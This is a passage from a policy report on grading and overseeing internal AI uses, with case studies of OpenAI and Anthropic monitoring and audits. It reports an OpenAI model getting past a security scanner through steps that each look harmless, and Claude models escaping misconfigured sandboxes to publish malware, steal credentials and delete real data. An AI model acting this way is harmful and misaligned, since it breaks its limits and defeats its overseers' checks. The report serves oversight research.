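The other common mistake is to apply the same heavy set of controls to every system above the threshold. A sandbox suits the research agents, but the key-rotation agent couldn't do its job in one because it has to change live keys. Misuse filters suit the contractor interface but would stop the research agents from looking for software flaws. Having a person approve every output is reasonable for a system that runs once a week but impractical for a chat service with 2,000 users. Using the same controls everywhere wastes effort on measures that don't help with a particular use, and staff may come to regard all of them as a formality.

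For every use under heavy oversight, Larkfield can require an owner, a prior review, monitoring, authority to stop the use, and independent checking. The reviewer can then choose the details according to the worst credible outcome. Letting each team pick its own measures would be worse, because teams would tend to pick the ones that take the least effort. A team that wants to leave out a measure the reviewer proposed should have to write down why.

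### What companies do now

OpenAI varies its safeguards by stage. In research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm on its own. At the internal stage, employees use the model for real work outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring from then on. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users.

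The safety review between stages covers the safeguards as well as the model. Before employees can use a model outside the sandbox, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays recorded sessions from Codex, its coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave. It then applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it applies to public use. Employees who use Codex must generally also use an automatic reviewer that sends actions that look risky back to them.

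OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its models with tools. In August, it required this monitoring only for Astra.

Stages are a good way to guarantee minimum safeguards, but they don't distinguish between uses within a stage. A model that summarises Slack messages and one that rewrites training code are both in internal deployment. The review also depends on people who want the model to pass. Under the OpenAI Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

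Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automated monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), and general security monitoring, in addition to whatever staff notice in their ordinary work. Using several kinds of monitoring makes sense because they rely on different records. A check on pull requests can catch a bad change whichever agent wrote it, but it will miss an agent that does damage without proposing any code. Coverage was still uneven in the summer, when Anthropic's sampling rate for some internal software was low.

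Companies differed even on basic points in late 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, surveyed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai about "broad internal deployment". One company said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another said it required the same effort as for public release. OpenAI cited its rule for models with Critical capability and said it had no such models at the time.

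The institute also asked whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One company had finished them before deployment and another after. A third had finished only the tests for cyberattacks, scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) and situational awareness (which includes a model knowing when it is being tested) before deployment.

Two companies reported giving staff access to helpful-only models only for a limited time and for a legitimate research need. One of them also reported logging all internal inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days. No company reported analysing every internal interaction for abnormal activity, or using live monitoring that edits suspicious outputs. One company wrote that its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use. This could mean that it carefully matches safeguards to risk or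 that it has no fixed rule, and we cannot tell which from a survey answer. The survey is better evidence of how little the companies agreed in 2025 than of what they do now, because OpenAI's practice has changed a great deal since.

### What monitoring costs

Some reports have exaggerated OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20% to compute. The percentage applies only to the inference (running a model to produce output) that OpenAI monitors, and the company said the overhead varies substantially between kinds of work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the figure correctly and says that OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for it. However, eWeek describes the overhead as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which would be true only if the cluster ran nothing but monitored inference.

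The difference matters for a budget. Suppose Larkfield spends $200 million a year on computing, and 30% of that is inference it wants to monitor. Monitoring would then cost $12 million, or 6% of the total, instead of $40 million. That is still more than the $5.2 million Larkfield would spend if heavy oversight cost $200,000 for each of its 26 uses.

A percentage also ties the cost of monitoring to how much computing a use consumes, which may have little to do with its risk. The key-rotation agent costs a few cents a week to run, so monitoring it at the same rate would cost about a cent. The research agents might cost millions. An organisation that can't afford to monitor everything could therefore start with its small uses, where complete coverage is almost free, and spend the rest of its budget on the large uses that score highest. A fixed setup cost for each use would weaken this argument,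 and OpenAI has not published a figure for it.

Alerts also take staff time. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which staff reviewed, and many of these came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level. If each moderate alert took two hours to investigate, the work would have kept two or three people busy full-time. That is a small team for a company of OpenAI's size, but Larkfield would have to draw those people from the small group that does its reviews.

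### Whether monitoring everything makes a threshold unnecessary

If automated monitors can read every action of every system, an organisation could skip the grading and monitor everything. This approach has considerable merit because thresholds depend on accurate grades, and a wrong grade can leave a dangerous use unwatched, as happened with OpenAI's July evaluation. Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models gained access to real organisations' systems during evaluations, according to eWeek.

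Monitors can also detect more than people do. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found further incidents. This is encouraging, but it compares the monitor only with what employees saw, so it does not show how much both missed.

But a monitor can only raise an alarm, and somebody has to decide how to respond. OpenAI's staff let the cyber evaluation continue after the alert in June. If a company monitors 300 uses without grading them, the people on call won't know whether an odd request from an unfamiliar account concerns a notes assistant or access to the model weights. They would have to work out how important each use is during an incident.

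Monitoring also often comes too late. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging a concern, but an agent can publish a key in less than a second. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that faster monitoring could eventually allow checks before an action. Until then, only limits on access can reliably prevent irreversible harm. Those limits cannot be the same for every use, because some jobs require dangerous access.

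Review before use is scarce for a similar reason. AI can draft the questions and look up permissions, but a person with enough standing still has to refuse a team's request. Larkfield has enough of those people to review about 25 uses.

The best arrangement is to include automated monitoring in light oversight wherever the organisation can afford it, and to use the threshold to ration reviews, restrictions and people's attention. This could change where the threshold belongs. Heavy oversight of the coding agent was worth $300,000 a year when it prevented 60% of the expected harm that light oversight would have let through. If light oversight now includes a monitor that catches some of the flaws behind that harm, heavy oversight might prevent only a further 40%, worth $200,000. It would also cost less, perhaps $150,000, because the monitor is no longer part of it. Heavy oversight would still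 be worth $50,000 more than it costs, down from $100,000, but a few uses with smaller possible losses might no longer need it.

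## When a use must be graded again

A grade describes a use as it was on the day it was graded. Larkfield's notes assistant scored 4 points and got light oversight, which was right for a tool that reads transcripts and writes summaries. Six months later, light oversight may no longer be right, depending on what staff have connected to the assistant since.

### How uses drift

Developers update customer products in visible steps, with release dates and version numbers, and avoid changing them too often because customers rely on them. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems are free of these pressures. Developers can keep training them on private data and connecting them to other systems, with no obvious moment to reassess them.

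A company that reviews models only before release would never review a model that it uses internally but doesn't release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses an unreleased model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and has no plans to release it. Anthropic did assess this model in its August risk report.

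A use can also change gradually while its model stays the same, as staff give the model another tool, open it to another department, let it work longer before anyone checks it, or relax a monitor that raised too many false alarms.

Suppose Larkfield regrades a use only when a single change adds at least two points. The notes assistant then changes as follows:

| Month | Change | Factor that rises | Total |
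|---|---|---|---|
| January | None; it only summarises transcripts | None | 4 |
| February | It gets its first tool, which books follow-up meetings once a person agrees | Capability, 1 to 2 | 5 |
| March | It can open and edit shared company documents | Access, 1 to 2 | 6 |
| April | It sends summaries to staff before anyone has read them | Autonomy, 0 to 1 | 7 |
| May | 500 contractors start using it, along with the 550 staff | Reach, 2 to 3 | 8 |
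| June | It also emails summaries to customers who attended the meeting | Irreversibility, 0 to 1 | 9 |
| July | It spends hours after each meeting working through the agreed tasks | Autonomy, 1 to 2 | 10 |

Every change is worth one point, so the rule never calls for a new grade. By July the assistant has reached the threshold for heavy oversight, but its owner still only has to keep the entry accurate. If somebody had proposed the July version in January, a reviewer would have examined it before it went into use.

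The changes also make one another more dangerous, which the points don't reflect. When the assistant gained access to shared documents in March, its summaries stayed inside the company. Whoever allowed it to email customers in June probably still thought of it as a tool for transcripts. Nobody considered that it could now copy a confidential document into an email to a customer without anyone reading the email first.

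### How accountants dealt with errors that build up

Accountants had the same problem with small errors that a company repeats every year. Suppose an error above $50 would be material for a company. Each year the company records $20 too much in expenses, and the excess appears on its balance sheet as a debt it doesn't owe. After five years the false debt is $100.

Some companies used the rollover method, which counts only the part of an error that arose in the current year. Under this method the error is $20 every year, so the company never has to correct it. Others used the iron curtain method, which counts the whole error remaining in the balance sheet. Under that method the error passes $50 in the third year and reaches $100 in the fifth.

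In September 2006 the SEC's staff issued Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108, which uses this example of $20 a year. The staff told companies to measure errors both ways and to correct their accounts if either amount was material.

The cumulative method catches the $100, but it misses errors that arise when a company corrects its books. Suppose the company removes the whole false debt in the fifth year by reducing that year's expenses by $100. Its balance sheet is now correct, so the cumulative method finds no error. But only $20 of the $100 belonged to the fifth year, so the company has understated that year's expenses by $80 and overstated its profit by the same amount. The yearly method catches this, and in such a case the SEC's staff expected the company to correct the earlier years' accounts instead, even though the error in each of those years was immaterial.

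Larkfield can likewise compare each use with its state last month and at its last full review. By July, the notes assistant had risen one point since June and six points since its last full review in January.

The monthly comparison is still needed to catch changes that reverse. Suppose a review in March finds that the coding agent merges 300 changes a week and that enough engineers are reading them. In May the company freezes most of its code, the agent's output drops to 30 changes a week, and managers move the engineers to other work. In September the freeze ends and the agent returns to 300. Its output is the same as in March, but it has risen tenfold since August, and the engineers who read its changes are no longer assigned to do so.

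Only a full review, in which somebody scores all six factors again, should reset the starting point for the longer comparison. If the office manager could reset it by confirming each month that nothing much had changed, Larkfield would in effect be back to using only the monthly comparison. A full review also catches changes too small to add a point. The assistant could go from 550 to 950 users and from ten-minute to fifty-minute runs without its score changing.

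### Grades that rest on the previous model

Developers often grade a new model by comparing it with the one before. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5's alignment risk (the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions) as very low, partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that grade. This shortcut is sensible when the new model really is no more capable.

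It works less well when each model is slightly riskier than the last. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. A label such as "very low" can stay the same through several such increases. Anthropic raised the rating to low in its August risk report, but its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to a gradual increase in what its models could do.

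Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raised this worry about Anthropic's tests for help with biological weapons. Graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz called the results a modest improvement and wrote that "the frog continues to boil". He agreed that the new model had probably not crossed Anthropic's next threshold, but he doubted that this way of testing would catch a model that did. He also wanted the company to state what result would have changed its decision. If a developer sets that figure before the test, a series of small increases will eventually reach it, even if each increase would be called modest when judged separately.

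### OpenAI's long-running model

The same difficulty can arise within a single session. In 2026 OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When the model ran into a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour because they were designed for short tasks, which gave a model little opportunity to persist.

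In one case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model tried again through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the scanner. But many safety controls judge one action at a time, and no single action showed the model's goal.

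OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that models tended to lose track of their instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reads a whole session as it develops and can pause it, so that the user can review what happened and decide whether to continue.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to connect to other employees' computing resources for no good reason. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention.

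This is good evidence that a cautious start can expose problems that tests miss, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had solved those problems. The company published no detection rates and judged the severity of the missed cases itself, and a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier misconduct. OpenAI has also kept adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often. This should reduce alert fatigue, but each adjustment could make the monitor miss slightly more misconduct, so it should be retested on the original cases after every few adjustments.

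For Larkfield, the case is a reason to treat a longer run as a change in the use, even if the model and its permissions stay the same, because safe work for ten minutes at a time does not show that an agent can work safely for ten hours.

### Many small risks together

A use can also need a new grade because of what has happened to other uses. Suppose 40 of Larkfield's uses run on its public model, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

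1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^40 ≈ 2%.

The combined risk is 2%, which would probably concern a manager who had seen only the figure for a single use. It would have been about 0.5% when Larkfield had ten such uses, so it has quadrupled even though no entry in the list has changed.

Failures of uses that share a model are unlikely to be independent. If the model misreads a certain kind of instruction, it may do so in all 40 uses in the same week. The table shows how this affects the risk when each use keeps its 1 in 2,000 chance of failing:

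| Source of the risk | At least one failure in a year | All 40 fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults in each use | 2% | Practically never |
| Half separate faults, half a flaw in the shared model | 1% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Only a flaw in the shared model | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |

A shared flaw therefore makes both a year without failures and a disaster more likely. Larkfield should expect an average of one failure every 50 years in all three cases, but in the last case the failures happen 40 at a time.

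Whether a shared flaw is worse than separate faults depends on how the damage adds up. Suppose one failure costs $1 million, but 40 at once cost $100 million because staff have no working tools to fall back on and there are too few people to respond. The expected yearly loss is then about $20,000 with separate faults and $50,000 with a shared flaw. If 40 simultaneous failures cost only 40 times as much as one, the expected loss is the same in both cases, although losing $40 million in one week might still be harder for the company to survive than losing it gradually.

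Larkfield's estimate of 1 in 2,000 may also be wrong for every use at once, since it probably rests on the same tests of the same model. If the true figure is 1 in 200, the chance of at least one independent failure rises from 2% to 18%.

Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks should consider risks that their models share, and Larkfield can do this with one group entry for each model. It should review the group whenever it replaces the model, or when the number of uses that depend on the model has grown by half since the last review. It can also switch a few low-scoring uses to a new version two weeks before the rest, so that some shared flaws appear where they do little harm. The monitor that watches the coding agent should run on a different model, because a single flaw could otherwise disable both the agent's judgment and the check on it.

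### Triggers already in force

Existing rules for regrading mostly concern models, not uses. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should update their assessment when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their reasons for accepting a model's risks have been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include material changes in the model's capabilities from further training, access to more tools, or more computing power at run time. The last two are especially relevant inside a company, because an engineer can spend an afternoon adding a tool or setting a model to reason for longer, without any new training.

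OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework restates this duty. Its example of a change in capability mentions only further training, but it separately lists serious incidents, as well as new uses and integrations that materially increase risk. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. Waiting for a new release makes sense for customers who will soon switch, but less so for an internal agent that will keep running on the old model.

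The Code's deadline is also weaker for internal changes. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before the changed version reaches the market, which may never happen with an internal version.

Anthropic has different tests for when public and internal models need a new risk analysis. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, the company publishes a new analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model, the test is whether it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of all the models already analysed. If so, Anthropic has 30 days to publish.

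Focusing on risk is sensible for internal models, since a modest improvement can matter a great deal in a model that does a company's research. Comparing each model with the last public analysis is also sensible, because it counts small unpublished improvements together. But the 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model meets the test, not when the model starts work, so a slow decision pushes back the deadline. And because the test compares models, it may not cover a team that gives an already analysed model permission to change a monitor.

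Scheduled reviews happen whether or not anyone notices a change. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. California and New York normally require quarterly summaries of risk from internal use and yearly reviews of a developer's framework. Kwon and Casper note, however, that neither state defines which changes require an update between those dates.

| Rule | What leads to a new assessment | Timing |
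|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | An event that undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | Before a deliberate change reaches the market |
| Anthropic's policy, internal models | Risks well above those already analysed in public | Within 30 days of the company's decision |
| California and New York | The calendar | Normally every quarter, plus a yearly framework review |

Reviews on a fixed schedule can come too often as well as too rarely. Anthropic once had to evaluate its models every three months and finished one round three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed testing. That is a fair reason, but a longer interval also leaves more time for drift.

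Anthropic's contractor platforms show why a company needs scheduled reviews. Constantin reports that the filters there were off for 11 months. No new permission or tool would have alerted anyone during that time. Quarterly reviews would have given at least three chances to find the gap, if the reviewer tested the filters rather than just asking whether they were on.

### The developer judges its own changes

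Words such as "material" and "significantly" leave much to the judgment of the company that would have to do the extra work. Kwon and Casper object that the EU Code lets developers decide which changes are material. A developer under pressure to keep a useful model running can nearly always find a measure on which the latest change looks small.

How large an improvement looks can depend on the measure. According to thezvi, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general capability index, roughly a month's progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic called Model 2 "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5 and noted that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That earlier jump was unusually big, so a smaller one could still deserve a full review.

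The evidence behind such judgments can be thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Opus 4.6, the model in question, had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer very informative. Staff who used the model every day were well placed to judge it, but the sample was small and hardly independent.

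Companies can also change the test. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and July 2026. One part of the definition concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and the July version clarified that this part would not be met if progress stayed at its usual pace, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic argued that a steady pace is a reason to expect the trend to continue, not to accelerate. This position is coherent, but it means that AI could be doing much of a laboratory's research without meeting this part of the test. In November, Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's decision that it had not reached the threshold, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9.

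Developers can fairly reply that somebody has to make the first judgment and that they know the most. No outsider could have identified Model 2 as a change worth assessing, because none knew it existed. Fixed definitions can also produce silly results when technology changes quickly. Anthropic has sometimes judged against its own interests, for instance when it raised its misalignment rating and disclosed Model 2. Even Mowshowitz, a persistent critic, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release and when. But he wants companies to honour their thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, and to have much stronger reasons before changing a rule that is about to affect them.

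A developer can limit its own discretion by writing down in advance what would overturn a grade. OpenAI's governance framework has the company record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to discuss the company's decisions since the last report to use certain higher-risk models internally, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. People may take more care with a decision if they know they will have to defend it in a few months.

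Larkfield can go further, because it grades individual uses and can define most of its triggers as facts that software is able to detect. It should regrade a use when:

- it gets a different model, a new tool or a new permission
- somebody turns off or loosens a safeguard
- people from a new department or an outside firm start using it
- its longest run without human review has doubled since the last full review
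- its score has risen by two points since the last full review, or its activity has doubled in a month
- it, or another use of the same model, has a serious incident or a near miss.

Regrading a use can take ten minutes in most cases. If each of Larkfield's 300 uses met a trigger four times a year, regrading would take 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. A use that reached 10 points or met an overriding condition would go to a reviewer. OpenAI similarly uses "lighter-touch" tests to decide whether a model needs a full reassessment. Larkfield should also score every use afresh once a year, and those at 8 or 9 points every three months, because a small change could bring them to 10.

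A use must be graded again before a planned change takes effect. The notes assistant would have met a trigger in February, when it got its first tool, and in most months after that. In July, Larkfield would have had to either review the assistant before letting it work alone for hours or leave that feature off, which would have kept it at 9 points. If a change was made without a new grade, the owner should reverse it until the use has been graded, unless reversing it would cause more harm than leaving it in place.

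## Who grades, who checks, and how to test the uses below the threshold

By July, Larkfield's notes assistant scores 10 points, including one for irreversibility because it emails customers. The office manager, who owns the assistant, disputes that point because staff can send a correction. Without the point, the assistant would score 9 and stay under light oversight, and the office manager would avoid a review. The argument is reasonable, and careful graders often differ by a point, so Larkfield needs to decide in advance who sets the final score.

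### Who proposes a grade and who settles it

The owner should propose the grade because they know the most about what the use does. A reviewer from outside the owner's team then confirms or changes it.

| Person | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Propose a grade; appeal against the reviewer's decision | Lower a grade |
| Any employee or contractor | Raise a grade until a reviewer has looked at it, within two working days | Lower a grade |
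| Reviewer | Raise or lower a grade | Grade a use that their own team runs |
| Disputes panel | Settle an appeal within five working days | Waive an overriding condition |
| Chief executive | Overrule the panel in writing, with a copy to the board | Waive an overriding condition |

Raising a grade is deliberately easier than lowering one, because a mistaken increase delays a team by a few days, while a mistaken reduction may go unnoticed for months. For the same reason, the higher grade applies during a dispute.

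Larkfield's panel could be the head of security and a researcher whose team has no stake in the use. In the office manager's case, they would probably keep the point because the assistant can open shared documents, and if a customer saw a confidential one, a correction would not undo the disclosure.

Reviewers have their own bias toward strictness, since people blame them for a missed danger but seldom for a month's delay. Owners therefore need a real chance to appeal, and Larkfield should track how often they win. If the panel sides with owners in half of all appeals, the reviewers are probably too strict. If owners never win, either the reviewers are very good or the panel isn't seriously considering the appeals.

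### What the record must contain

Somebody who has never met the owner should be able to read the record of a grade and understand how Larkfield reached it. The record needs:

- the facts on the day of grading, with permissions copied from the system rather than from the owner's memory
- a reason for each of the six scores, and where to check it
- any assumption that nobody has tested, such as that a sandbox has no route to the internet
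- the safeguards that the grader left out of the score
- who proposed the grade, who confirmed or changed it, and what anyone who disagreed argued
- the changes that would call for a new grade.

The losing argument belongs in the record because it may become right later. If Larkfield stops the notes assistant from opening shared documents, the panel's reason for the disputed point largely disappears. A reviewer who can read that reason will notice this at once, instead of having to start again with only the number.

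Larkfield can test its records by removing the scores from a few of them and asking a reviewer who has not seen them to grade the uses. A one-point difference is normal. If the new grade falls on the other side of the threshold, either the record leaves out something important or the definition of a score is too vague.

### Effective challenge

US bank regulators ask for "effective challenge", which depends on a reviewer's expertise, independence and standing. A reviewer who lacks any one of these is much less useful.

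A reviewer without expertise may accept a team's assurance that the coding agent cannot edit its own tests, whereas an engineer would check the agent's account permissions. The engineer who built the agent has the expertise but lacks independence, having spent a year on it and perhaps hoping for a promotion if it succeeds. A junior analyst from another department might have both but be unable to delay the launch. Criticism can then continue for a long time without consequences, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank.

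Expertise and independence are hard to combine in an AI company, because the people who understand a system best are usually those who built it. Anthropic's staff survey about automated research had this problem. Larkfield could ask its research team to review the coding agent and the coding agent's engineers to review the research agents. But two teams that review each other both have a reason to be lenient, so rotating reviews among at least three teams would be better.

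The team proposing a use should not make the final decision about it. Like a company that wants to avoid restating its accounts, the team has a motive to find respectable arguments for leniency. But it also knows more than the reviewer, who loses nothing if the work is late, so it should be able to supply the facts, argue its case and appeal.

### An internal audit team

Somebody also has to check the reviewers. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that AI developers adopt internal audit, which is already standard in listed companies and banks. Internal auditors would check whether the company's controls work, rather than grade uses themselves, and would report directly to the board, which makes it harder for managers to suppress criticism.

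The proposal divides audits into three levels. A model-level audit checks, for example, whether capability tests and filters work as the company believes they do. A system-level audit covers logging, access controls and monitoring, and a governance-level audit covers who can approve, escalate or override a decision. Gomez and colleagues judge that model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities but are also the most expensive and go out of date fastest. Governance-level audits are the cheapest, and their results last longest.

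The system and governance levels matter most for a materiality threshold. Larkfield's auditor could compare the list of uses with the accounts that can reach the model weights, then examine every grade lowered in the past year. If most of the reductions came shortly before a launch, the auditor should ask why.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Outsiders are more independent, but giving them access to code and logs creates a security risk. The proposal describes advantages of a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. This would suit Larkfield, which has only 600 staff. The auditors need access to technical records as well as policies. Auditors who read only the policies would probably have missed Anthropic's contractor gap, because a single technical setting caused it.

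This is a proposal, so it does not show that internal audit would prevent incidents at an AI company. Gomez and colleagues also cite Jonas Schuett's earlier warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founder. A board that always defers to the founder would do little to help auditors stay independent.

### Sampling the grades

Larkfield also needs to look for mistakes among its 274 uses under light oversight. Once a year, an independent checker can pick 40 at random and grade them again without seeing the old scores. At half an hour each, this would take 20 hours.

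If ten of the 274 deserved heavy oversight, a sample of 40 would have about an 80% chance of including at least one of them. If the checker found none in the sample, as many as 18 under-graded uses could still remain at the 95% confidence level. The checker can also look at every use that scores 8 or 9, where a small error matters most, but needs to count those results separately because uses near the threshold are not a random sample of the 274.

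If the checker finds a mistake, Larkfield should correct that grade and look for other tools misgraded for the same reason. A second tool like the key-rotation agent, for example, would suggest that Larkfield had missed other small, routine tools with dangerous access.

### Sampling the runs

A grade can be right on paper while the system misbehaves, so Larkfield should also sample what its uses actually do. Suppose the uses under light oversight run 50,000 times a year, and reviewers read 300 runs chosen at random and find no faults. If a fraction *p* of all runs contain a fault, the chance that 300 runs contain none is

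(1 − *p*)^300.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. Larkfield can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, which still allows 500 faults a year. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of the limit.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every fault they see. If they catch only half, the limit doubles:

| Runs read, with no faults found | Possible faults in 50,000 runs if reviewers catch all | If they catch half |
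|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1,500 | About 3,000 |
| 300 | About 500 | About 1,000 |
| 1,000 | About 150 | About 300 |
| 3,000 | About 50 | About 100 |

Larkfield can estimate how many faults its reviewers catch by planting some, as it did with the coding agent's changes.

Whether 500 faults are tolerable depends on how serious they are. Five hundred misspelt names in meeting summaries would be a nuisance, but sending 500 confidential documents to customers would be a disaster. Sampling can therefore support light oversight when the worst likely fault is mild, but it provides little assurance when a single fault would be intolerable. This is another reason to have overriding conditions.

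Reviewers would also learn little about small uses from a simple random sample. A tool that runs once a week accounts for 52 of the 50,000 runs, so a sample of 300 would include, on average, only 0.3 of its runs. Larkfield could instead choose the uses first and then read a few runs of each. The limits in the table would no longer apply directly, because small uses would make up a larger share of the sample than of all runs, but the reviewers would be more likely to find a small tool that was going wrong.

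The people who assigned the grades should not be able to cancel these tests, as U.S. Bank did with its own.

### Anthropic's two searches

Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare events. An organisation has to search its records to find them, as Anthropic did in 2026 after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic's July search found three break-ins by Claude in about 141,000 test runs. Anthropic later explained that the search covered runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It had used an AI agent to search, partly because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff identified those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target.

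Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents but nothing else as serious.

All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malware in the main public repository for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data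 in bulk and deleting records.

The July search could show what Claude had done in the runs it covered, but not whether Anthropic was right about which runs had internet access, because any run that proved the company wrong would have been outside the search. Anthropic blames the agent's search method for the omission, and a better search might well have found the missing runs. But to test a belief about access, a company has to examine some runs it believes had no access. Larkfield should likewise test the entries in its list that record internet access as "none", as well as those that record it as open.

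The larger search could also miss a run that reached the internet without leaving an obvious address in the transcript, or an attack that Claude failed to identify. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat everything as a simulation. The reviewer in the larger search did identify that incident, so it may have been less easily misled.

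Reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag could show whether the scan often missed internet access. But it would be almost useless for finding another attack. If ten attacks remained, Anthropic would have to read about 120 million of those transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Anthropic's experiments also support hiding the original grader's reasoning from a checker at first. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the earlier context. People differ from language models, but they can also talk themselves into a conclusion. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem in its July report, which had made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements about them.

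### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders can question assumptions that everyone inside a company shares. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models could not yet do enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on its safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

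These reasons matter more than the agreement. A low rating that depends on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model, so Anthropic cannot carry it forward without reassessing it.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument but not check the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

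METR had much more access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Readers can't fully check that judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. The lightweight October review had no redactions, but the reviewers may have seen fewer secrets, so a report without redactions doesn't necessarily mean that the investigation was more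 open.

METR has expertise and a good deal of independence but limited standing. It can publish a disagreement if the terms allow, but it cannot make Anthropic change a rating.

### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

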